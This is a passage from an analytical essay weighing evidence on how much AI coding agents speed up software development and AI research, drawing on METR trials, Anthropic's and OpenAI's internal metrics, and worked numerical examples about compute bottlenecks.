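The researchers take this as evidence that the extra apps weren't serving small groups of users better either. But the number of successful apps can rise even when a larger share of them fail. Suppose a store goes from 40,000 new apps a month, of which 21% reach ten ratings, to 70,000, of which 14% do. The number that reach ten ratings rises from 8,400 to 9,800. Some people may have found an app that suits them better, even if total use stayed the same.

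The flat totals have two main explanations, and the data can't separate them. The extra apps may be worse, because AI made them easy to publish but nobody tested and improved them enough. Or they may be just as good but compete for the same limited attention. The data also cover little more than a year of coding agents, and new apps can take time to find users. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own staff, whose users don't have to find it in an app store.

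### Randomised trials of speed

None of these studies assigned AI at random, so some of the gains could reflect who chose to use it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has run two trials that avoid this problem. In the first, from early 2025, 16 experienced open source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

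That result is now out of date, and it was never very precise. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reproduces it exactly from METR's data. But with a different method of accounting for the small number of developers, the plausible range runs from 0.2% faster to 41.6% slower, which barely includes no effect.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part before and 4% less for the 47 newcomers, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates include no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) pools both groups and estimates a 6% speedup, or 12% on the tasks where developers had expected AI to help most.

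METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20.

Suppose a developer has seven tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and three that each take 20 hours without AI and two with it. If all ten enter the trial, AI cuts the total from 95 hours to 41. If the developer keeps the three longer tasks out, researchers would measure no speedup. METR's developers didn't go this far, but the example shows why METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. Tasks had also become hard to time because people worked on something else while an agent ran.

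METR believes developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. It is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and trials that assign each developer to use AI for everything or nothing. Any of these could give a better estimate of how fast people finish a task, but none would show whether anyone uses the result.

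### What nobody has tested

These results support Wolff's claim that writing code is no longer the bottleneck, but they add to the doubts about his account of the past. If implementation had been by far the slowest stage, a large increase in code should have raised releases by much more than 20% or 30%.

They also don't show that learning from users is the new limit. At the company with the target, changes queued for review before any user saw them, so releasing faster wouldn't have shortened the queue. Most new apps on Apple's store get fewer than ten ratings in three months, so their developers may have very little feedback to learn from, however often they release.

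None of the studies compared teams that get feedback quickly with teams that get it slowly. A company could do this by giving all its teams the same agents and randomly assigning half the teams to release every day and the other half every two weeks. The number of pull requests would be a poor measure of success, because daily releases may simply encourage people to make smaller changes. A better measure would be how many of the new features customers were still using six months later.

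## Case seven: whether more code speeds up AI research

At most companies, faster coding can at best lead to more or better software, but at an AI laboratory it might also lead to better AI, which could then write its successor's code even faster. That is why figures like Wolff's 90% appear in forecasts of AI progress. In its coverage of Anthropic's June report, Fortune (2026) cited the company-wide share of AI-written code as part of the case that AI is heading toward recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable.

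Wolff's figure is weak evidence for such a forecast because it covers a product's code. Fixing the order in which Ctrl-Y pastes lines doesn't improve the next Claude model. Research code matters more directly, since it prepares training data, trains models and tests them. But even research code is only a means to a result, such as finding that one training method works better than another. A researcher might write 10,000 lines to test an idea that fails, or improve a model by changing a single number. Claude Code can still help indirectly, because Anthropic's researchers use it in their work.

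### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. The number of lines per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code rather than only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked for longer on their own. Because the count is per engineer, hiring alone doesn't explain the increase.

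Anthropic calls the number "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity, not quality. Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save the company four years of work if it would never have made them without Claude.

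The company's research staff gave a lower estimate. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of them, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, a new Claude model, as without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat smaller. METR (2026) had little confidence in a survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, partly because of the small sample and the way the company framed the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

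The research group Epoch AI has tried measuring code by the hours a person would have needed to write it. It had three AI models estimate this for each of about 7,500 pull requests and took the median. By this measure, a five-line fix that needs a day of investigation can count for more than 500 lines of routine code. However, the models saw only a sample of each change, and the measure doesn't account for whether the work was useful.

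### Thirty thousand changes a day

Anthropic's output kept growing after the June report. According to Anthropic (2026), the company merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day by September into its monorepo, a single repository that holds the code for many projects. Wang and his co-authors point out that Claude Code has a separate repository, where the number of merged pull requests grew much more slowly over the summer.

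Twelvefold growth is probably too high an estimate, because it compares an average for May with 30,000, which looks more like a record. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. Growth from 2,500 to 17,000 is about sevenfold. Anthropic also replaced pull requests with a new kind of change request during the summer, so a "change" in September may not be the same size as one in May.

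The number of changes strained the systems that store and test the code, and Anthropic now considers those systems its bottleneck. Its automated checks fetch the code about 25 million times a day. A compressed copy is more than 25 gigabytes, so fetching a full copy each time would move over 600 petabytes a day. A team of seven built a replacement for Git, the standard tool for storing versions of code, and the company finished moving to the replacement within five months.

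Anthropic describes the demand for merging code as "practically infinite". If so, the number of merges partly reflects how many changes its systems can handle, and it could rise again after the next upgrade even if no one makes a discovery.

### Choosing what to try next

Anthropic's June report also includes tests that are closer to research. In one, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against expecting gains like these in real training runs, because the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved. The test also has a fixed goal and an exact score, which much research lacks.

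Another experiment left more of the decisions to Claude. It tested whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. On Anthropic's scale, 0% was the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The resulting method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

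To test judgement more directly, Anthropic found 129 moments in real Claude Code sessions when a researcher had started on a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

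Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so this result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. If researchers chose badly in one decision out of ten (an invented figure), Claude would have the better idea in about 24% of all decisions (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). At that rate, a researcher who always followed its advice would usually do worse. The improvement between models is more informative than either percentage, since all the models faced the same moments.

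### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, tracks how often the company's agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. In October, the latest month covered, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

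*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding tasks. Inference code runs a finished model to answer users' requests. A laboratory whose agents fail at most of this coding on their own could still report that AI writes 90% of its code, because the agent has written all of the code even if an engineer had to correct the agent five times before it worked.

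Part of the rise from 23% to 46% may come from researchers choosing different tasks. Suppose agents finish 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If easy tasks grow from 26% to 72% of what researchers hand over, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46% even if the agents haven't improved. OpenAI acknowledges that its mix of tasks changed. That change seems unlikely to explain the whole rise, because it would have to be very large and the models also improved over those months.

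OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. In interviews about GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's models, they credited people with the ideas they were asked about. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The interviews are a small sample of opinions, but they cover research ideas, which a count of code or completed tasks leaves out.

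### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. The news agency AP (2026) made the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before.

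The estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the ratio was 1.4.

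*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the change. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so progress would be about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it.

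| Measure at Anthropic | Increase | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged per day | 7 to 12 times | September 2026 with May 2026 |
| Lines merged per engineer per day | 8 times | second quarter of 2026 with 2024 |
| Staff's estimate of their own output | 4 times | with and without AI, March 2026 |
| Rate of improvement on well-specified tasks | about 2 times | since October 2025 with the period before |

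The rows cover different periods, so the ratios between them don't mean much. But the studies of other companies also found that measures closer to the finished product rose less than the amount of code. The last row may understate how much more research Anthropic is doing. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, a laboratory has to do more research every year to keep the same pace.

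Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's public estimate in August was that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The difference also matters for judging risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

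### Why ten times the code isn't ten times the research

Research needs computing power as well as code. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 100 experiments a week. Its researchers used to prepare 80, and one in 20 led to a better model. Agents now let them prepare 800. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Prepared | Run | Improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 80 | 80 | 4 |
| Ten times as many experiments prepared | 800 | 100 | 5 |
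| The same, with twice the success rate | 800 | 100 | 10 |
| The same as the second row, with experiments that need half the computing power | 800 | 200 | 10 |

Preparing ten times as many experiments yields only one more improvement a week, because 700 of them never run. Choosing better experiments or making the training code more efficient would help much more. The second is one way good code can speed up research, and Claude's results on the small training program suggest it is good at this kind of work.

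OpenAI had some evidence that chips were scarce, which it published in September in an earlier report also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). In the week after it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59%. Researchers moved other work onto the free chips, which offset about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments to run. The same report shows that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record high in August, but OpenAI's supply of computing power had also grown, so the increase can't be credited to agents alone.

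OpenAI expected its overall progress to be slower than the growth in code and experiments because, as in Amdahl's law, the tasks that agents do badly become the bottleneck. High-level planning was still a minimal part of its agents' output, and a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months.

Anthropic argues that this may not hold progress back for long. Big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is good at much of that work. Even if it never learns to choose good research problems, people could spend nearly all their time choosing them and leave the rest to Claude. That is a reasonable reason to expect more acceleration, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year. But according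 to Anthropic, progress also depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run at once and how quickly the results come back, and neither improves just because people have more time to think.

### Measuring the pace directly

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) piloted a more direct test. All participants tried to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours of active work as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could hold back the jobs they didn't want to do without AI, which had spoiled METR's earlier trial. But the pilot covered only one task with a clear score, and it compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people are with AI than without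 it.

For a whole laboratory, the results to measure are the models. Benchmarks are becoming less useful for this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code. A laboratory could greatly speed up that stage without changing the loss.

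In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also asks laboratories to publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents and how they divide up their computing power. By Anthropic's own count, Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development, up from under 1% in February. This figure measures research more directly than the share of code does, but it relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and it measures who does the work rather than how fast the models improve.

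A laboratory could get better evidence by tracking how much computing power it needs to train a model to a fixed level of ability. If that amount began to fall faster than before, the laboratory's research would be speeding up, regardless of its chip supply. To find out how much of the change came from AI, the laboratory could give similar research teams equal computing power and randomly assign some an older model for several months. Those teams would work more slowly while competitors carried on, so the laboratory may never run the experiment.
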